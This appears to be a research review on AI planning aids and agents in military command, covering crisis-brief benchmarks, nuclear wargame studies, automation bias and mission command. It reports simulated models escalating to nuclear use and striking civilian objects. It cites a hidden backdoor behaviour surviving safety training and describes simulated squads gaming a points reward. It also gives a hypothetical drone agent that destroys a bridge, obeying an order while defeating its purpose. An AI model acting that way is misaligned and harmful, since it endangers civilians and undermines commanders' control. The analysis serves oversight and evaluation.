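Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. They listed 1,257 things that a good brief should include or avoid. The best of 20 models got 62% of them right. The 16 models in the main comparison included 58% of the points stated in a single document, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those they had to infer.

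In one of the crises, American forces are protecting Cuban civilians from their government. Claude Opus 5 listed the government's weak points in one part of its brief and proposed publishing evidence of killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the government's hold on power, although it had all the facts required to do so.

Omissions made up about 60% of the points the models missed, and they are hard for a reader to notice because the brief contains no wrong sentence. The models scored lowest on listing what the commander still needed to know (31%) and also did poorly on identifying the decisions ahead (38%). These parts of a brief matter most when the situation might be new. At the river crossing, for example, a good brief would tell the commander to find out whether the departing trucks were loaded.

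The models also made three to five of the listed mistakes per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Making five of the models reason for longer changed their scores only slightly, and not always for the better.

It is hard to know how bad 62% is, because no people wrote briefs for comparison. A 3,000-word limit also forced the models to leave things out, and some scored higher without the limit. Another language model graded the briefs, and its grades matched the majority view of a four-person expert panel 78% of the time. Competent people can also score poorly on an expert's checklist, as they did in the Army's tests of adaptive thinking.

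### Language models in crisis games

Other researchers have studied what language models choose to do in a crisis, where there is often no correct answer to score them against. In 2024, Max Lamparth and five colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' answers. Those models are several generations old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. The studies below are newer but have no human players.

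In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each player forecast the other's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because a random accident in the simulation escalated GPT-5.2's choice. These rates are alarming, but no humans played the game for comparison, so nobody can tell how much its design contributed to them.

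Payne's games include a case similar to the battalion's radio silence, in which a useful sign stopped being reliable. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, partly because its opponents learned that it usually held back. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of those games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it announced, and forecast a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for most of the game, but it instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

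A person might well have made the same mistake. There were also only a few such games, and Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines differed from the rest in other ways.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models in thousands of variations and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may explain some of the disagreement. A commander who asks once can't tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

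The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the model. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate. But a model that relies on a country's reputation could be slow to detect a change in that country's behavior. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese rather than English.

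In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) looked for legal and moral errors in 90 simulated crises. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all chose to attack civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. These rates are out of date, but an armed force could use the same method to compare the models it is considering now.

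### Who found the situations new?

The table shows how new each test was to the people and the system taking part.

| Test | New to the people? | New to the system? |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Partly: it included other services' weapons | No: developers improved the tools during practice runs |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Largely: the problems went beyond their normal training | Only slightly: the problems were new, but the documents supplied the facts |
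| MASH, May 2026 | Partly: it combined air, space, cyber, sea and land | No: developers revised the tools as they went |
| DASH, July 2026 | Partly: the rules of engagement changed | Possibly, for the same reason |
| AGAMOTTO (Corbett) | No people took part | No: it trained on the battle it had to fight |
| *IFPV* | No comparison with people | Not established |
| Brazilian manual test (Dantas and colleagues) | No | No: it had the manual |
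| MA-Bench (Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues) | No people wrote briefs | Partly: the crises were unseen, but the doctrine was familiar |
| US–China wargame, 2024 | Partly: a fictional crisis between familiar rivals | Partly, for the same reason |
| Nuclear crisis games (Payne) | No people took part | Partly: an opponent's habits changed |
| Nuclear policy questions (Jensen and colleagues) | No people answered | Partly: the scenarios were invented, but drew on published research |
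| Targeting simulations (Drinkall) | No people took part | Partly: the crises were invented |

There is fairly strong evidence that AI planning aids do well on well-specified problems. When the facts are written down and correct, the best software can produce more workable plans than people under pressure, and far faster. The evidence about new situations is much weaker. "Partly" in the right-hand column usually means that the system had not seen that particular scenario before, not that its earlier experience had become misleading.

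None of these studies secretly changed a situation so that a good plan became a bad one and then measured whether officers and software detected the change. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme came closest, but mostly in games and with older AI agents. Current language models might do well on a military version, given their results on ARC-AGI-3. DASH 3 cannot show whether they would, because a tool can score 97% by using correct data well and still be unable to detect when the data become wrong.

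The Air Force may already have a small part of the missing evidence. In the July 2026 experiment, its research laboratory used software to measure how each run went, with and without the new tools. If those measurements include how long the crews and the tools kept proposing plans that broke the new rules of engagement, they would be more useful here than another viability score.

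## What happens to people's judgment when the AI's advice is wrong?

Armed forces that use AI planning aids usually count on a person to catch the aid's mistakes. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports one of the most careful tests of that safeguard. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, used a program that helped them find a way around storms.

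### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Each pilot used one of three versions of the program to solve the same four problems. In the first version, the pilot drew a route on a map, point by point, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitude. In the second, the pilot could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. The third had all these features and displayed a suggested route as soon as the problem appeared.

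In the third problem, an aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered across its path. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested going east through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and the gap could have closed. Only one of the ten pilots who had to draw their own routes chose the eastern one, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who saw the suggestion immediately.

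*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, written for NASA by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that four times as many pilots accepted a poor plan with one version as with the other. That is four pilots compared with one, out of 20 in total. If five of the 20 would have chosen the poor route whichever version they used, chance alone would split them at least this unevenly about 30% of the time.

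Before choosing, nine of the ten pilots who saw the suggestion immediately also worked out a route in another direction, compared with five and three in the other groups. Several drew a route to the west, noticed moderate turbulence in its last third and dropped it. They then fell back on the eastern route without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. The suggestion had become the default, so the pilots looked harder for faults in the alternative. A commander who asks the staff for a second option could easily do the same.

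The first problem gives stronger statistical evidence. All 30 pilots went north around a line of storms, but 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took the one it suggested, which passed close to the storms. Only two of the ten who drew their own chose that route, and six kept further away. These ten drew their routes one leg at a time, which made them zoom in on the point where the route turned towards the storms, and some began to wonder whether the weather might move. The other pilots mostly looked at the suggestion on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. Both routes were reasonable, so the suggestion did no harm in this case. The researchers had not foreseen the difference, although they had designed the experiment to look for effects of this kind.

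Drawing routes by hand also had drawbacks. In the second problem, four of the ten pilots who did so went south into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking eight minutes longer. Three of the ten had never looked at the winds. In the third problem, one pilot flew all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than he needed to. The pilots were worse than the computer at searching through many possible routes but better at doubting the forecast, if something made them look closely at it.

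Within this group, pilots with more flying hours did no better than the others. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, concluded from both groups that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the options. At the river, then, a recommendation to cross tonight could make the commander more inclined to believe that the enemy is leaving.

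### Cadets who could check the answer

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Layton and colleagues thought labels like "overreliance" explained little, since the pilots' mistakes depended on what the screen led them to look at. But the labels are useful for counting, and researchers have now counted both kinds of error among future army officers.

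*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received an opinion that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

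The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about twice as high, at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, according to the researchers' statistical model. On either measure, the cadets' rate was a little under half the civilians'.

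Part of the difference may have nothing to do with military training. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI. The civilians also got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, while the cadets got 77%. It is sensible to follow an adviser on a task you can't do yourself. However, the cadets still did better after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores.

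Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading, because Kahn and colleagues counted every trial in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, which seems to include trials where the participant's first answer was already right. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 of 516 trials, and the AI would have been right in only about half of the 516. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets must have misidentified the aircraft at first in almost nine out of ten of the trials where the AI was right, even though they had identified most of the aircraft correctly in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

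The main result covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see all three features and compare them with a guide, so wrong advice contradicted something they could see. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of the analysis because one feature was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice. The harder rounds most resemble a new situation. An officer watching hundreds of driverless cars approach a checkpoint has no guide to compare them with, and if an AI labels them as civilian traffic, there may be nothing on the screen to contradict it.

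Cadets in the experiment also changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) as when they read that it was still being tested (4.6%). The tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other, because Kahn and colleagues had decided at random whether each piece of advice would be right. They treat the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it looks like good judgment, but the cadets could not use the test record to predict which advice was right. A test record can be equally uninformative in a new situation, because the testers worked under the old conditions.

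### Doctors with a mistaken adviser

Doctors provide better evidence about what happens when checking is difficult, because they often judge ambiguous images. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 40 breast scans looked. The researchers had deliberately made the AI's suggested rating wrong for 12 of the scans. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

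Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong. They had also spent years reading that kind of image. A commander in a new situation may be more like the inexperienced radiologists, whatever his rank.

Automation bias varies greatly from task to task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found it in its purest form in only about 7% of cases. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time even when they are demonstrably wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

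People may not trust machines any more than they trust other advisers. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice that people had written, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whatever the label. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Armies already have remedies for officers who defer to a confident intelligence chief, and some of these may work for AI too.

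An AI can also do harm by agreeing with someone who is wrong. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology study in which the AI sometimes repeated a pathologist's mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour. Its agreement strengthened the mistake, an effect the researchers called "false confirmation". Surprisingly, time pressure weakened this effect. Counting how often people change their minds to follow bad advice would miss this error, because the person keeps the same answer and becomes more certain of it.

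Showing people how the AI reached its answer may increase their trust more than it improves their judgment. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a plain version of an OpenAI model with an agent version that used tools and let physicians follow its reasoning. Physicians distrusted 52.9% of correct answers from the plain version and 4.6% from the agent, although these percentages are based on 37 and five cases. They trusted similar shares of incorrect answers, 27.4% from the plain version and 23.9% from the agent. Officers might therefore accept more good advice from military agents that display their sources and reasoning, without becoming much better at spotting bad advice.

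### Why an aid can help on average and fail in a new situation

Doctors may still be better off with AI than without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 of them (9.1%) and became less accurate in 32 (0.6%), or about 15 improvements for every reading made worse.

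The exchange depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose officers working alone make the right choice 60% of the time. Good advice raises this to 90% and bad advice lowers it to 30%. If *p* is the share of cases in which the advice is good, then their success rate with the aid is

90% × *p* + 30% × (1 − *p*)

In familiar conditions, where the advice is good 95% of the time, the officers choose correctly in 87% of cases. If the enemy changes its methods and the advice is good only 20% of the time, they choose correctly in 42%, compared with 60% without the aid. They do worse with the aid than without it when *p*, the share of advice that is good, falls below 50%. Nobody in the headquarters can observe *p*, and a trial in familiar conditions measures it when it is highest.

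A good record can also make people less able to notice when the advice turns bad. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Officers will usually get those first experiences in training and in quiet sectors, where the advice is mostly good. They may receive good advice hundreds of times, and so have reason to stop checking it, before it turns bad.

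In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better one working alone, teams tended to gain when the person was better and to lose when the AI was. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI.

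Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that access to GPT-4 in a 2024 trial did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In a second trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. A 2026 trial found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Doctors with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the later trials.

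An officer who overrules the software on well-specified problems like those in DASH 3 may well make the plan worse. In a new situation, the officer may judge better than the software, and Vaccaro's result suggests that the team could gain from this. But the officer first has to realise that the situation is new, and may have been right to defer to the same software a few days earlier.

### Vincennes, Patriot and Minab

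Military disasters are harder to interpret than experiments, because several things usually go wrong at once and nobody can repeat the event with different software. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use it as an example of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

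The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system had the right data and the people went by a wrong report. The ship's recordings showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had heard that Iranian F-14 fighters might be nearby. Aegis did not indicate that the plane was an airliner, and its displays did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some later analysts also think that the system had reused the plane's original track number for another aircraft, which really was descending. If so, an officer who asked about the old number would have received correct information about the other aircraft, and the mistake would have been more a failure to obtain the machine's information about the airliner than a refusal to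 believe it.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a clearer example of people trusting a machine too much. During the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the software misclassified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

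The British inquiry into the Tornado found several causes. The software's criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world and were not specific to the threat from Iraq. The plane's device for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily ask anyone else what they were seeing, and they had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The person who approved the launch had almost no way to find out that the software was wrong.

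The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and reported in 2005 that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, Patriot was likely to misclassify one eventually, even if such errors were very rare. The aircraft and missiles were familiar, but the numbers of each were new, and operators should have trusted an alarm less as a result.

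Much less is known about the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed about 120 children during the war that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir, whose Maven system American forces were using to find and process targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether an AI recommended the target or what the person who approved it saw, so Minab can't yet count as a case of automation bias.

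Outdated intelligence would be enough to cause such a strike, even if the software and the approval process worked as intended. If a database lists a school as a military building, an AI that reads the database correctly will treat the school as military, and an officer who checks the recommendation against the same database will find that the two agree. Only a different source, such as a recent photograph or someone who knows the town, could reveal the mistake. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI. The Patriot case supports their warning regardless of what the Pentagon finds about Minab.

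### Does relying on AI erode commanders' skill?

So far, the people checking the AI have learned the job without it, but the next generation of officers may not have that chance. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop intuition by repeatedly exercising their own judgment under uncertainty, so an officer who regularly defers to an AI will develop less of it. They also worry that if many people share the same AI systems, fewer will see a situation differently, and so fewer will notice when it is new. They base their argument on the writings of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and do not measure any loss of skill.

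In *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, Klein (1997) warned the US Air Force that experts need to search for information actively, and that software that processes it for them could produce "mentally blind" commanders. He took the idea from a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, a man who regained his sight after decades of blindness but did not look at things unless told to.

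Klein's examples come from people who had worked both by hand and with computers. Officers who directed fighters from AWACS radar planes told his team that they had understood the air battle better in earlier jobs on the ground, where they marked each aircraft on the screen with a grease pencil. The most skilled weather forecasters sometimes plotted data by hand because the computer's plots were too coarse. The Air Force's forecasting software required a fixed procedure, which helped novices produce mediocre forecasts but hindered experts. These are experienced people's own reports of what they had lost, and such people often prefer the methods they learned first.

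Research on airline pilots gives the argument some support. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If command is similar, the skills most at risk are the ones commanders need in a new situation.

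In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Within months of its introduction, that rate had dropped to 22.4% in examinations done without it. The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop. But each doctor had done thousands of examinations, so if the AI was the cause, even well-established skills can fade quickly.

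Unlike pilots and endoscopists, most commanders get very little real practice that AI could replace. Software that can simulate a plausible enemy at any hour could give young officers more practice at making decisions than earlier generations had, provided they make the decisions themselves and see the results. But they could instead spend their early careers approving options that an AI agent has already ranked, and learn mainly how to approve them.

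An army would find it hard to tell which was happening. The Polish centres could detect a drop of six percentage points because their doctors examine patients every week and can count what they find. A brigade commander may face a really new enemy once in a career, so the skill could decline for 20 years before anyone noticed.

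## Can an AI take the place of a subordinate who acts on the commander's intent?

Armies have long handled new situations mainly through mission command, in which superiors state the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to act as events change. An AI agent that could work this way would be much more useful in a new situation than one that can only carry out a plan. But officers do this less reliably than military manuals suggest, so a fair comparison has to start with how well people actually do it.

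### Orders for when the plan fails

The U.S. Army's 2019 manual traces mission command to Prussia, whose army Napoleon routed at Jena in 1806. Prussian reformers came to believe that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better to threats and openings if they had the authority to decide. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, did not expect any plan to hold beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. He wanted generals to issue only the most essential orders and leave the tactics to subordinates. He thought a general who kept intervening took over other people's work and soon had more than he could do.

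The Germans called the method *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics, and wrote it into their regulations in 1888, after three wars. A commander gave a subordinate a clear goal, the resources for it and a deadline. The subordinate chose how to reach the goal and had to adapt to what he saw, even if that meant disobeying earlier instructions.

War on the Rocks points out that the method's American origins are more diffuse than this Prussian story suggests. The Army's 1905 regulations already advised that when a situation might change before an order arrived, the order should stress the object and leave the means open. The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Command and Control* covers "mission command and control" and low-level initiative. It contrasts this approach with detailed command, which tries to remove uncertainty by gathering more information and keeping decisions at the top.

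The Army's manual lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Army writers were still citing the 2019 edition in August 2026. Two months later, the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) called for soldiers to sense, decide and strike faster, but also described war as "a human contest of wills" in which judgment matters.

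Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. It usually also lists the key tasks. For the brigade at the river, the purpose might be to open a route for the rest of the division before the enemy can bring up reinforcements. The key tasks might be to secure one crossing that can carry tanks and to stop enemy artillery from hitting it. In the end state, the brigade would hold the hills beyond the far bank, with the crossing intact. None of this mentions the bridge or the ford, so a company commander who finds the bridge in ruins still knows what the brigade is trying to achieve.

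According to the manual, commanders should write the statement of intent themselves and keep it to a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Throughout the Second World War, the British field marshal William Slim had his staff write the rest of his orders but always drafted the intention himself.

This method is hard to apply to a river crossing. The manual lists river crossings among the operations that may need tight central control, because many units have to coordinate their actions, whereas a pursuit leaves more room for initiative. Even in a tightly controlled operation, according to the manual, subordinates should use their initiative once their orders stop making sense.

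### How often captains understood their commander

In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army lieutenant colonel, tested whether subordinates can do what the doctrine requires. *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes his exercise with four active-duty battalions: two tank, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry. Each battalion commander received an order, based on a real training scenario, to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. The battalion's staff had a week to write its own order, including a statement of intent. Its four company commanders then had a week to write theirs and brief them back. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

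Shattuck's team then wrote two unexpected situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their specific mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished the mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to deal with both. Each battalion commander predicted what the company commanders would do, and later judged whether their responses matched the prediction.

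Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 responses. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these (53%) matched their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the expected response by coincidence. Another three of the 17 were substantially different from the expected response, but the battalion commander accepted them because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of the 32 responses (34%) matched.

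The lower figure may be too harsh. According to the Army's manual, agreeing on the outcome matters more than agreeing on how to achieve it, so a different response along the right lines could be what mission command should produce. Removing only the coincidences leaves 14 matches, or 44%. Shattuck also compared the responses with what the battalion commander expected, not with what would have worked, so some of the mismatches may have been better ideas.

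The sample is also small. If the 32 episodes were independent, a result of 34% would be compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 52%. The real range is wider, because each company commander responded twice and each battalion commander judged eight responses. Still, even a rate of 52% would mean that trained officers missed their superior's intent in almost half of the cases, in an exercise without the danger of combat.

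Those who failed generally didn't refer to the statement of intent. One decided to move his company when there wasn't time, and the enemy would have caught it from the side. A few refused to act without more information. Some had been told where enemy units were but didn't include them in their assessment of the battle, and some used a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently from their superior.

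The failure most relevant to new situations was that some company commanders stuck rigidly to procedure. When something major and unexpected happened on a neighbouring part of the battlefield, they would not leave their assigned mission, even though the event threatened the larger goal the mission served.

Shattuck partly blames training, because Army schools had officers write statements of intent but gave them almost no practice interpreting them. He also identifies a difficulty that training can't remove, which is that a commander writes the intent for the battle he imagines, but his subordinates need it only when the battle turns out differently.

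Current software should be able to avoid several of these failures. It can check every decision against the statement of intent, retain every report and calculate how long a company takes to move. It is harder to interpret the intent correctly in circumstances its author never imagined. Rerunning Shattuck's test with AI agents in place of the company commanders would show how often they interpret it correctly.

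### Competence

A commander who delegates infers some of a subordinate's abilities from others. The commander can assume that a captain who can plan a night attack can also read a map, but somebody has to check whether an AI agent that can do a hard task can also do an easier one. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, gives an example from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes people 30 hours, but it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

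In 2023, the leading models had an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert four minutes. By August 2026, that length had risen past 16 hours, the most that METR can reliably measure. But it is hard to predict the models' failures from their successes. Cody Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer who wants the armed forces to command AI agents as subordinates, proposes certifying them task by task, much as the services already certify people and units. A commander would then know which familiar tasks an agent can do. But a new situation may require a task the agent was never certified for, and the commander then lacks the general impression he could fall back on with a captain.

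Certification also applies only to the version that was tested. Unlike a captain, an agent can start behaving very differently overnight if its model is retrained, so Nichols wants specialists to revalidate models after every change.

### Trust

The manual describes trust as mutual and slow to build. Subordinates show more initiative if they believe their commander will support the outcome of their decisions, and commanders delegate more to people whose judgment they have seen in practice. An AI agent has no career to protect, so it does not need to be assured of its commander's support, which could be an advantage. The Army has long struggled to give its officers enough freedom to act on their own judgment, and students at its War College identified peacetime bureaucracy as one obstacle to mission command, according to War Room.

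Commanders can't always wait for trust to develop. In a large war, units move between commanders so often that, according to the manual, commanders should assume a basic level of trust in newcomers because they share the same doctrine and training. Shattuck's company commanders had served under their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not clearly do better, although a sample of 16 people is large enough to reveal only a strong effect. An AI agent should therefore be compared with a competent stranger rather than a long-time comrade. But before giving that stranger a company, the Army has watched him for years in conditions much more like those in which he will command.

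Agents can also fail together because many may run on the same model. Suppose each of ten company commanders has a 10% chance of misreading a situation, independently of the others. The chance that at least five of them misread it is about one in 600. If ten identical agents with the same 10% error rate receive the same information and always respond to it the same way, the chance that all ten misread the situation is 10%. Both figures are extremes, because officers from the same schools share some mistakes, and language models often answer the same question differently when asked twice. But ten agents will usually be more likely to fail together than ten officers, and a failure across a whole brigade is much harder to recover from than one company's mistake.

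Ordinary testing may also miss the shared weakness. Nichols cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave models a hidden behaviour and found that it survived safety training. But engineers who find such a flaw can correct every copy at once, which an army cannot do with its captains.

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, argues that an AI's past reliability is least reassuring when it produces plans or assessments of what the enemy intends. Nobody can check such an answer in advance, and the outcome may not show whether it was right, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available. The same is true of plans written by people, but a colonel who doubts a captain's plan can ask for the reasons behind it. Pfaff notes that many AI systems do not make their reasoning accessible.

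### Shared understanding

Suppose the brigade commander puts an agent in charge of the drones watching the river and instructs it to make sure no enemy vehicle crosses the bridge before dawn. The agent works out that destroying the bridge is the surest way to do this, and does so at midnight. It has followed the instruction, but the brigade can no longer attack over the bridge at first light as planned.

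The agent has followed the instruction exactly and defeated its purpose. A captain would have known why a brigade camped beside a river cares about a bridge, even if nobody had mentioned the attack. Developers see milder versions of this mistake in training. In the AGAMOTTO tests, for example, simulated squads could earn more points by creeping towards the enemy than by fighting.

A current language model would probably spare the bridge if its instructions mentioned the attack, and might do so anyway, since it has read a great deal about bridges and wars. Its main handicap is not knowing what nobody has written down. The captain may know that the colonel lost half a company in street fighting last year and will accept almost any delay to avoid fighting in another town. If the ford turns out to be mined and the only other crossing leads through a town, this will affect the captain's decision.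 No order mentions it, and the colonel may not realise that it needs to be mentioned.

Armies check that subordinates understand their orders by asking them to explain the orders back. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman that he wanted Joseph Johnston's Confederate army broken up and the resources behind it destroyed. He left Sherman to decide how, but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied within a week, restating the goal and adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies, which showed that he understood why Grant wanted all the armies to move together.

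A commander can question an AI agent in the same way, and far more thoroughly, because the agent doesn't get tired. The commander can ask what it would do if the bridge fell, if the enemy surrendered or if the division no longer needed the route. In the example above, one such question would have saved the bridge. But a good explanation from a model is weaker evidence than one from a captain, because a model can explain a purpose fluently and still fail to apply it. In its brief on the Cuban crisis, for example, Claude Opus 5 included the right facts but never connected them.

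### Initiative

Disciplined initiative means acting without orders, or departing from them, when the commander's purpose requires it. This is probably the hardest principle for an AI to meet, because the freedom a subordinate needs to be useful in a new situation also makes its mistakes dangerous. An agent that always keeps to its orders repeats the error of Shattuck's most rigid company commanders, but one that can set them aside must judge correctly when they no longer apply. In DARPA's tests of unannounced changes, agents often failed to notice the changes.

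American policy leans towards obedience. According to Nichols, a national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons so that these systems "respect the chain of command". This is a sensible requirement for a weapon, but the more strictly developers hold an agent to its orders, the less it can do when those orders are out of date.

An agent can also go wrong by believing what it was told. Nichols describes three evaluations at Anthropic that caused real-world incidents because a set-up mistake gave the models internet access, although they had been told they had none. A good subordinate sometimes has to notice that an order assumes conditions that have changed or never existed.

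As a hobby, Nichols runs dozens of AI agents in his basement that look for underpriced computer hardware and buy it within limits he has set, even when he can't be reached. He says he learned to convey intent to them by failing and refining his approach. This shows that agents can act on a stated purpose without constant supervision, at least in a task that gives quick and clear feedback. Nichols acknowledges that this is weak evidence about war. The worst his agents can do is lose his money, only he checks their results, and they face no enemy.

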